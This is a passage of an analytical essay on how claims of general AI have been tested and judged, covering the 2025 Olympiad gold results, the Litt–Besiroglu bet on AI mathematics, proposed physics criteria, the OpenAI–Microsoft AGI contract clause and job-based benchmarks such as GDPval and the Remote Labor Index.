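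On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Two days later Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced the same score for Google DeepMind's model. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold.

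Only Google had entered officially, and the Olympiad's graders had marked its proofs. OpenAI had asked three former medallists to mark its answers. OpenAI announced first, soon after the closing ceremony, while the companies that cooperated with the organisers had agreed to wait longer out of respect for the students. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had spoken to an Olympiad board member, who asked only that it wait until the ceremony was over.

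The mathematician Terence Tao raised a more serious problem. He pointed out that small changes of format, such as giving students several days per problem or letting a team leader submit only the best of six answers, could turn a student who might miss a bronze medal into a reliable gold medallist. He therefore declined to comment on any result whose methods the company had not disclosed beforehand. Official marking answers only part of this objection, because a grader who reads a proof can't tell how much computing power went into it or how many drafts the system threw away. But Christiano's rules limited hours and attempts rather than computing power, and they allowed self-grading, so the objection did not affect the forecast, and Christiano accepted that an AI had won gold.

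Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued instead that the medals were weak evidence of progress because of that year's problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates each Olympiad problem for difficulty. An ordinary exam has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 Chen rated the five problems that the AI systems solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. So the 2025 exam had five problems no harder than those AI could already solve and one far harder. Epoch AI was still impressed by the systems' reliability, because each had only one submission and wrote five proofs in ordinary language without a gap.

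This argument is convincing about what had changed since the spring of 2025. It has much less bearing on the 2021 forecast, because the earlier successes that made the medals unsurprising also came after 2021. Its main relevance to that forecast is that winning gold depends partly on that year's exam. Christiano had recognized this when he raised his figure to 8%, and he made a second forecast to avoid this dependence, giving AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four years.

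The results narrowly favored Christiano on that forecast. He had defined the hardest problem as the sixth, except in years when the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In 2024 Google's systems solved the sixth problem, which very few contestants managed, but it was algebra. Under the exception, the third problem counted as the hardest, and they did not solve it. In 2025 the sixth was the combinatorics problem that neither company's systems solved. Yudkowsky had never given a probability for this event, so Christiano earned no credit for it.

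How AI won gold at the Olympiad is more relevant to scaling than the medal itself. Christiano had thought that any gold would probably come from a traditional theorem-proving program in a year with favorable problems, but it came from LLMs. OpenAI said that its model was not built for the Olympiad and used no tools, and that the gains came from general-purpose reinforcement learning and from letting the model think for hours. Google used a version of its general model, though the company had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. These results came from methods that can be scaled further, and they fit the broad version of the scaling hypothesis that Amodei defends.

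Yudkowsky won the one item on which he and Christiano had both given numbers, whether AI would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The result did less to settle how suddenly AI advances. Google's systems had scored 28 points the year before, enough for silver, though with more time than contestants get, so reaching gold took seven more points in a year. One reader who reviewed the 2021 exchange between the two men in 2025 thought Christiano looked slightly better overall, because he had predicted more investment and revenue before AGI and a smoother rise in programming ability.

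### A sceptic who judged his own bet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet about mathematical research, where nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists. Olympiad problems, by contrast, have known solutions, and students can solve them in an afternoon. The bet began in March 2025, when Litt mocked inflated claims about AI on X, writing that AI would smell flowers for you and "It'll be the flower too." Tamay Besiroglu, who had conceded his own bet against rapid progress in 2023, took the optimistic side.

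*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms of a bet between Besiroglu and Litt. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, the best AI models can write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. The models must work without detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing power per paper. Litt is the judge. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so his break-even probability was 25%.

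Litt explained in the comments that the $100,000 was a rough guess at what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper. The ability had to be repeatable, because he and Besiroglu wanted to know whether AI could outdo top mathematicians at research. But if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own, he would expect that to be enough. He also said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear, for example if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others.

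Other commenters doubted that anyone could verify the condition about guidance, because companies with billions of dollars at stake might announce a result and leave out how much mathematicians had helped. One pointed out that, more than six months after the Olympiad, the public still didn't know exactly how the companies had won gold.

Litt was still cautious in an interview with Epoch AI after the Olympiad. He thought the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or middling Olympiad problem. In his own fields, algebraic geometry and number theory, he found that models mostly looked for something close in the literature and added a step or two. They could not do any task that takes a person six months, and he expected them to produce good research mathematics once they could. He estimated that AI raised mathematicians' productivity by at most one or two percent.

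In February 2026 he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes his explanation that he had misjudged what existing models could do, let alone future ones, and that this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. He described the standard there as the "best few papers" of 2025. That is stricter than *Annals* quality, since one commenter estimated that the journal publishes about 40 papers a year, so by expecting to lose on those terms he conceded more than the bet required.

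Two events that summer moved Litt further. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an Anthropic model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebra. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, called it the first AI solution outside his own area to a problem big enough for him to have heard of. Another mathematician cautioned that finding it took real insight and more than a one-line prompt. Litt posted at two in the morning that he could not stop laughing. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Litt said "It's a big deal," as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

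He conceded within days, less than eighteen months into a five-year bet. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, an interview from 10 August, he said no AI had yet met the terms but he expected one to do so very soon. He therefore conceded before OpenAI's manuscripts of October and the Riemann proof of November.

### What Litt had misjudged

Litt had expected slower progress. He told Be Giant that a person who knew everything the models knew in 2025 would almost certainly have been doing very good mathematics, and the models weren't, so he concluded that they lacked some other abilities. Some of those turned out to be much easier to acquire than he had expected, and others were unnecessary because the models were so superhuman in other ways.

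He had also assumed that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In August he thought AI's good work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

Some bettors had made the same assumption. One commenter on Besiroglu's page reasoned that at $100,000 a paper, a company could match a year of the *Annals* for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which he thought would be worth more than all the mathematics that people do in a year. The company could then do the same for AI research, so he concluded that a win for Besiroglu would basically mean that a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, was under way. His arithmetic is right, but his argument works only if the ability covers all of mathematics. If AI can write excellent papers only on the problems that suit it, more money soon buys less. This is a good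 reason to treat Besiroglu's win as weaker evidence about general AI than either man would have thought in 2025.

### Whether the terms were ever met

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so these results came much closer to meeting Litt's condition on guidance than earlier ones had.

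The cost condition is harder to apply. The model made progress on about one problem in eleven. If the $100,000 has to cover failed attempts too, as one commenter understood the terms, each attempt could cost at most about $9,300, even if all 372 results had been good enough for the *Annals*. If only 20 had been, the limit would be $500. If the money covers only the successful attempt, the condition is much easier to meet. Besiroglu's page doesn't specify which reading is correct.

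The Riemann hypothesis was proved six weeks later. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie within 1/2 of the line, but had never proved any smaller fixed distance. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions that AI had already reduced the distance to 3/8 when Alpöge announced a full proof on 20 November. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's Claude, and they wrote the proof in 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof was correct.

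Litt had named this result as sufficient, but only if an AI produced it autonomously. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. By his account, Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end, with dozens of steps that amazed him. The terms exclude detailed guidance relevant to the research, which Alpöge gave by steering Claude to the right approach.

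The $100,000 limit may be less of an obstacle than the size of the proof suggests. At ten tokens a line, 17.4 million lines come to 174 million tokens. At $25 per million tokens, writing them once would cost about $4,350. Claude could therefore have written about 23 times as much, including failed attempts and reasoning, before reaching the limit, though it may well have written more than that.

So on a strict reading, the Riemann proof would not have won the bet, though Litt had promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases. OpenAI's manuscripts might have won it, but someone would have had to pick out the number theory and compare it with the journal. Nobody had a reason to do so after August, because Litt had already conceded.

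Having the sceptic as judge worked in several respects. Litt knew the field well enough to recognise an *Annals* paper, announced his tie-break rule two months into the bet, and ruled against himself with more than three years left. His concession is easy to trust because he stood to lose money. The main drawback is that he conceded on a prediction about AI rather than a judgement of a particular paper, so outsiders never saw the standard applied. And if he had decided in 2030 that the AI papers weren't quite good enough, nobody could have told whether he was applying high standards or being stubborn. A small panel of number theorists, reading AI papers mixed with human ones, would have avoided both problems.

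Litt's talk *The End of Mathematics* (2026), which he published the day after the interview, suggests that a panel would still struggle to apply the word "autonomously", because a paper can meet every condition about prompts and still owe its main idea to a person. Litt says that some of the autonomous results have a "last mile" flavour, in that the AI finishes a problem after other people's deep recent work. He adds that models can nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas, and that several colleagues have stopped discussing unfinished work for this reason. Companies also repeat one another's results, and knowing that a model has solved a problem is itself a useful hint.

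### The Riemann proof as evidence about scaling

Selection effects weaken the evidence from most of the 2026 results. If a model attempts 4,000 problems and solves some, the solved ones are those that happened to suit it, and solving them may be weak evidence that it can solve the problems people care about most. Yudkowsky argued that the Riemann hypothesis is different because mathematicians and AI forecasters had named it for decades as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could have chosen it for being easy for machines.

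The announcement also surprised nearly everyone. Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus forecast a proof in 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that these figures were slightly out of date because many forecasters don't update their forecasts continuously. When asked, Claude gave a 0.05% probability of a proof within a 40-day window.

Yudkowsky concluded that the same methods should make AI very good at anything whose results people can test, including the design of better AI. The Riemann proof supports the general claim better than the claim about AI design. LeCun already exempts mathematics from his criticism of LLMs because a program can check every step, so the proof would not change his mind. Experiments in AI research, by contrast, take days, cost money and give noisy results. Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree about how far methods that work with an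 instant checker carry over to fields where checking is slow.

The proof is strong evidence against the view that a network trained on text can only rearrange what people have already written, since the proof didn't exist in any text. As with Astra's success at the ARC games, nobody can tell from the proof how much scale contributed, and here a mathematician also worked alongside the model. The proof is also relevant to two tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage, computer-checked proofs and major discoveries.

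### Quantum gravity and a good story

In February 2026 Litt asked whether an LLM could invent the notion of a scheme, a foundational idea in modern algebraic geometry, or ask the right question. He admitted that this was a high bar and that he might not clear it himself. Two well-known criteria for general AI set the same kind of bar in physics by requiring a new theory rather than a proof of a given statement.

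David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, has long held that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that a chatbot's fluency is no sign of it. In September 2025 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, asked him whether he would be convinced if a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it had done so, including which problem it had been thinking about and why it had chosen that one. Deutsch said he thought he would, and Altman agreed to treat it as the test.

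A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with quantum mechanics, which describes matter at the smallest scales. Physicists have worked on it for most of a century. It is hard to use as a test because they might not recognise success. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at about $10^{19}$ billion electronvolts, and the largest particle collider reaches about $10^4$ billion, which is too low by a factor of $10^{15}$. Theorists have argued for decades over whether string theory, the best-known candidate, is on the right track. An AI could produce an equally elegant candidate and start another such argument. Its theory would be more likely to persuade physicists quickly if it also explained a number they have measured but can't derive.

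The system's story of how it found a theory is also hard to check. The story is meant to rule out a system that finds a theory by trying billions of candidates without understanding any of them, but LLMs write fluent accounts of their reasoning whether or not those accounts match what happened inside the network. A judge would do better to look at records made during the work and to give the system a new problem that only someone who understood the theory could solve.

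Deutsch's criterion also has no deadline, so no failure can ever count against Altman's side. It can be resolved in the narrow sense that Deutsch can announce he is convinced. It therefore describes Deutsch's own view clearly, but other people can't easily use it as a test. The 2026 mathematics results don't meet it, because people chose the problems.

### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

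Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of full AGI. Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The answer would be easy to mark. General relativity says that the point at which a planet comes closest to the Sun moves forward on each orbit by an angle

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)},$$

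where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to 43 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers already had that figure in 1911 and couldn't explain it, so a model might adjust a wrong theory until it fitted. The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better check. A paper that Einstein published in 1911 gave half the value that general relativity gives, and nobody measured it until 1919. A model that only repeated the best physics in its training data would therefore get the wrong answer.

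The 1911 date makes the task easier than it sounds, because by then Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need. If the prompt asks the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity, the model is also given the problem. Choosing that problem was a large part of Einstein's achievement, and Litt and Deutsch think current systems lack the ability to make such choices.

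Leaks of modern knowledge into the training data are the greatest practical danger. Scanned copies of old books often carry modern introductions, and libraries get dates wrong. One paragraph about curved spacetime could spoil the test. Reward training adds a subtler risk, because the people who set the practice problems would know general relativity and might unintentionally steer the model towards it. An open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis avoids these risks because no one knows the answer yet.

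A failure would also be hard to interpret. The surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what current models learn from, so a supporter of scaling could say that the model had too little data. Under the scaling hypothesis, data and computing power should grow together, but the test would let only computing power grow. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test, so the bar is well above ordinary human ability.

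Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing if scaling suffices for AGI and a 1% chance if it doesn't. A pass would multiply the odds that scaling suffices by 20. A failure would multiply them by 80/99, or about 0.81, which would lower a 50% credence to 45%. Those numbers assume the developers have prevented leaks. If a leak could produce a pass 10% of the time whether or not scaling suffices, a pass would multiply the odds by only about 2.6.

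Hassabis's proposal could become a proper test if developers tried it on many discoveries instead of one. They could train models with different cut-off dates and ask each for theories that came soon afterwards, such as quantum mechanics from the physics of 1924, the structure of DNA from the biology of 1952 and plate tectonics from the geology of 1960. Later cut-offs would also provide more training text. Historians of science could check the training data for leaks of later knowledge before anyone saw the results, and physicists, biologists and geologists could agree in advance on the predictions each theory must make. Success on several of these theories would be hard to dismiss, but if a model found none, despite writing good papers in the style of the time, critics of scaling would regain the kind of evidence they lost with the mathematical results of 2026.

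## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft tied billions of dollars to AGI, while people who bet on it have mostly risked a few hundred or a few thousand. Under the companies' 2019 partnership, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so they needed a definition of AGI and someone to decide when it had arrived. They revised these terms over the next seven years and apparently dropped them in April 2026.

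| Version | Test of AGI | Who decided | What a yes would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Kept the new technology from Microsoft |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profit, on top of the older test | Apparently still the board | The same, but only once early investors could expect their full return |
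| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Ended Microsoft's revenue share and exclusive rights, but not its access to models |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

### The Charter's words in a contract

The definition comes from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) dates to 9 April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher bar than the usual one in one respect, because the systems must outperform people, not just match them. The definition also seems to include manual work.

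"Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. Suppose that desk workers in some country work 45% of the hours and earn 60% of the wages, and that AI outperforms people at all desk work but no other work. AGI has then arrived if we count wages, but not if we count hours. "Outperform" could also mean either doing better work or doing equally good work at a lower price. OpenAI has used other definitions too. An older page on its website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses "generally smarter than humans", and in a court filing OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning work.

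In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion, and received exclusive cloud-computing rights and a commercial licence. OpenAI said that it needed money for computing power but that building a product would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its mission was for AGI to benefit everyone, so investors could profit from what came before AGI without owning AGI. The company's 2018 offer to investors, an exhibit on The Verge's list, had already warned them that it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

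The wording of the 2019 contract became public only in 2026, as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the agreement repeats the Charter's definition almost word for word, except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular. A lawyer could have argued that a single system had to meet the definition by itself, so a programming agent, a legal assistant and a warehouse robot would not together count as AGI. Marcus insisted on the same rule in the bet he offered Musk.

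Microsoft may have given up rights to AGI easily because AGI seemed remote. In an internal discussion in early 2018, the head of Microsoft's AI research wrote that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI", according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected most of the money to come from OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

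### A board with an interest in the answer

The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access by determining that the company had reached AGI. OpenAI would gain from that finding, because it would keep its most valuable technology from its largest investor. Board members could answer a charge of self-interest by pointing out that they owed their legal duties only to the nonprofit. Altman wrote to Musk in 2018 that he was inclined to take no shares because he liked being "completely unconflicted".

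In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he returned within days with a new board in place. During the negotiations, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible members. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejected one, and his chief technology officer gave another a "strong strong no". California Insider reports Nadella's testimony that he had proposed mostly general business leaders, and testimony from the foundation's chairman, Bret Taylor, that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Even so, Microsoft had a say in choosing the people who could have declared AGI to its disadvantage.

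If the board had declared AGI and Microsoft had sued, a judge might have considered only whether the board had decided honestly and on reasonable evidence, without deciding whether the system met the definition. Musk's first lawsuit, filed in a California state court in February 2024, asked more directly for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew it that June, before any judge had ruled on that.

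### One hundred billion dollars

In December 2024 the news site The Information described a later agreement, which the companies had signed in 2023 and not disclosed. According to the report, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would have achieved AGI "only when" it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older test, so the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

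Paul Thurrott, who writes about Microsoft, called the threshold "patently ludicrous" in *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*. He reasoned that the partnership would last basically forever because OpenAI had never made a profit. He assumed that the $100 billion was annual, but it was a total. The words "only when" make it a necessary condition, so a chatbot would not have become AGI just by earning that much, though a real AGI would not have counted until it could.

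The threshold makes sense as protection for an investor, because without it OpenAI could have declared AGI before Microsoft got its return. OpenAI had also capped what its investors could earn. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and saying "bye".

Court records from 2026 indicate that most of the $100 billion AGI threshold probably came from Microsoft's target return on its investment in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion from investments of about $13 billion. According to California Insider, the target was to rise with inflation, and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Four 20% increases would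 take it to $191 billion. If the AGI threshold rose along with the target, the companies had agreed to a definition of AGI that became harder to meet every year, whether or not AI changed.

Profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence because either can exist without the other. If 200 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, revenue is $48 billion a year. At a 40% profit margin, the company earns $100 billion in a little over five years, even if the chatbot isn't better than anyone at their job. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about that much in 2024, mostly from advertising.

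If five companies each had a system that could do nearly any job, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the computers. A company that spent $500 billion a year on computing and kept a 1% margin would earn $5 billion a year, so it would need twenty years to reach the $100 billion profit threshold, even though it had AGI from the start. A company can also choose to show no profit. In its 2018 offer to investors, OpenAI reserved the right to put all its cash back into research and warned that it might never make a profit.

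The reported wording of this version refers to "the ability to generate" profits, so OpenAI could have supported a declaration with an optimistic forecast and Microsoft could have disputed it with a pessimistic one. A court could have applied this version more easily than the Charter's if it had referred to profits already earned, which accountants could have added up. When the report appeared, a pessimistic forecast was easier to believe because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Any delay helped Microsoft because it kept its rights in the meantime.

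### The panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may earn unlimited profits but must also consider a public purpose. Microsoft had an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure because it had put up 85% of the investors' money in 2019. The Decoder reported in June that Microsoft was withholding consent because it wanted the AGI clause removed.

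They compromised in October. OpenAI (2025) announced that once it declared AGI, an "independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and the terms split its other rights according to whether they depended on AGI:

- It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
- It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
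- Its exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through Azure, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with it until the panel verified AGI.

The first of these terms had already undone the clause's original purpose before April 2026, when most observers say the clause ended. The 2019 contract denied Microsoft access to AGI, but the new term would give it access for years. After that change, the clause mainly determined when payments and exclusivity would end.

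The switch was still worth a lot. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives OpenAI's payment as 20% of revenue. In a year with $50 billion in revenue, OpenAI would have saved about $10 billion if the panel agreed that year rather than the next. Microsoft would have lost the same sum as a partner but, in effect, recovered a little over a quarter of it as a shareholder. With that much money at stake, OpenAI could not reasonably have remained the only judge.

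An outside panel was an improvement, but the companies did not publish what it would measure. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* noted that nobody knew who would sit on it, who would choose them or how they would decide. The same article called AGI a "formal, technical milestone" that required thinking across domains and learning independently, but nothing in the announcement supports that. A panel applying the profit threshold would have needed accountants, while one applying the Charter's wording would have needed people who could compare AI with workers in hundreds of occupations. The process also began only when OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel could reject a premature claim but, as far as the terms show, could not act if OpenAI stayed silent. A court would probably have deferred to the panel unless one side could show bias or a failure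 to follow the agreed procedure.

The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, two months before making it a condition in the new contract. Nadella had dismissed AGI milestones as benchmark hacking that February. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came, which would let OpenAI set the criteria after seeing what it had built.

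On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new investors and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft that nothing had changed between the two companies. The statement included the line "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" but not the definition itself (OpenAI, 2026).

### "Independent of OpenAI's technology progress"

Two months later the companies rewrote the deal. Under the terms of 27 April, which Willison quotes, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The Decoder, in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and Directions on Microsoft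 (2026), an independent analyst firm, interpreted them the same way.

The reading holds for payments and exclusivity, since neither now depends on AGI. The quoted terms do not mention AGI or give a reason for removing it. They also do not mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, which had been due to end in 2030 or at AGI, so that condition might survive in the unpublished contract.

Both companies had good commercial reasons for the change. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, above all Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in it. It was also preparing to go public. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports* describes a document for investors in which OpenAI listed its dependence on Microsoft as a risk, though a spokesperson called this a standard disclosure. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap on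 payments at $38 billion, equal to 20% of $190 billion in revenue, and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. A known maximum is much easier to explain to shareholders than payments that end when a panel recognises AGI. Microsoft can now count on payments that no declaration of AGI can stop.

Critics of OpenAI think the public has lost a safeguard. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written against the restructuring, argues that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit because they believed the public would be harmed if a company with a profit motive developed AGI. Fortune (2025) reported the related objection that profits meant for charity would go to investors and employees, along with OpenAI's reply that its foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to helping society cope with AI. The critics are right that the 2019 exclusion expressed the founders' purpose, but it is less clear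 how much protection it gave, because it depended on the board acting against OpenAI's main source of money and computing power. Hood doubted the other safeguard, the cap on profits, in 2019, when she wrote that it was larger than 90% of public companies and so not "terribly constraining".

The jury trial in Musk's second suit began in federal court in Oakland on the Monday the companies announced the new terms. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. The exhibits made the contract's definition public, but the jury never had to apply it. The court dismissed his claims on 18 May because he had filed them too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A public share offering could reveal more, since companies normally have to file their important contracts, but PitchBook reported that OpenAI planned to submit its first papers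 confidentially.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era", which had no effect on what the company owed Microsoft. Six months earlier, a formal declaration that it had reached AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to contest it. Money may still depend on AGI in another contract. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* relays a report by The Information that Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If so, Amazon and OpenAI also need a definition of AGI and someone to judge whether OpenAI has met it, though they would not have to use either if OpenAI went public.

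## Jobs, productivity and growth as tests of general AI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by comparing machines with people at paid work, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft ever published a way to make the comparison. Nils Nilsson, a longtime AI researcher at Stanford and the research institute SRI, had proposed one in 2005. His article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs would pass if they could "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", according to the wording quoted by the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. Until programs pass, researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably.

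Nilsson's test measures what machines can do, whether or not anyone employs them. Two markers that AI executives put forward in 2025 instead measure the economic effects of using machines. Nadella said the real benchmark was the world growing at 10%, and Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. A machine could pass Nilsson's test without any change in growth or unemployment.

### Scoring the employment test

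Scoring the test requires a list of jobs, a way to weight them, and a rule for what counts as doing a job acceptably. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists occupations and breaks each into tasks. The rule is harder to settle. If a job counts only when an AI can do all of it, an AI that can do 95% of the tasks in every occupation scores zero, even though employers might need far fewer people. Under the same rule, an AI that can do every task in half of all jobs and none in the rest scores 50%.

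*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes close to scoring the tasks. Experienced workers provided over 60,000 evaluations of AI's results on more than 6,000 text-based O*NET tasks that an LLM could attempt. AI improved gradually across most tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If that continues, a score that counts whole jobs could stay near zero for years and then climb quickly, because AI would become able to do the last few tasks of many jobs at about the same time. The study leaves out physical work, which Nilsson's test includes.

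### Two tests on paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on a narrower range of jobs. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, including lawyers and nurse managers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Workers in these occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied the accompanying files. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a person and by an AI, spending over an hour on each comparison.

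At the launch in autumn 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the professional or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since. A score near 50% means that the AI's work is close to the expert's in quality, because two equally good professionals would each win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. It doesn't mean that AI can do half of the work. The judging is also noisy. Human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and some could probably guess which work came from a machine, since xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

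*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gave a very different result the same autumn. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations, small games, audio editing and data analysis. Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the original and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best of six agents succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

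| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work tested | Tasks from 44 office-type occupations | Whole projects in 23 categories of freelance work |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Question for the judges | Which deliverable is better? | Would a reasonable client accept the AI's work? |
| Best score at launch, autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

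The scoring rules don't explain the gap. If anything, they should narrow it, because an AI as good as the freelancer would pass most projects on the Remote Labor Index but win only about half of its comparisons on GDPval.

Project length explains some of the gap. Suppose an AI matches a professional on 47.6% of seven-hour tasks, and a longer project is a chain of such tasks that must all succeed. The AI would then succeed on about 5% of 28.9-hour projects. But the median project took 11.5 hours, and the same calculation gives about 30% for that length, so most of the gap must come from the kind of work.

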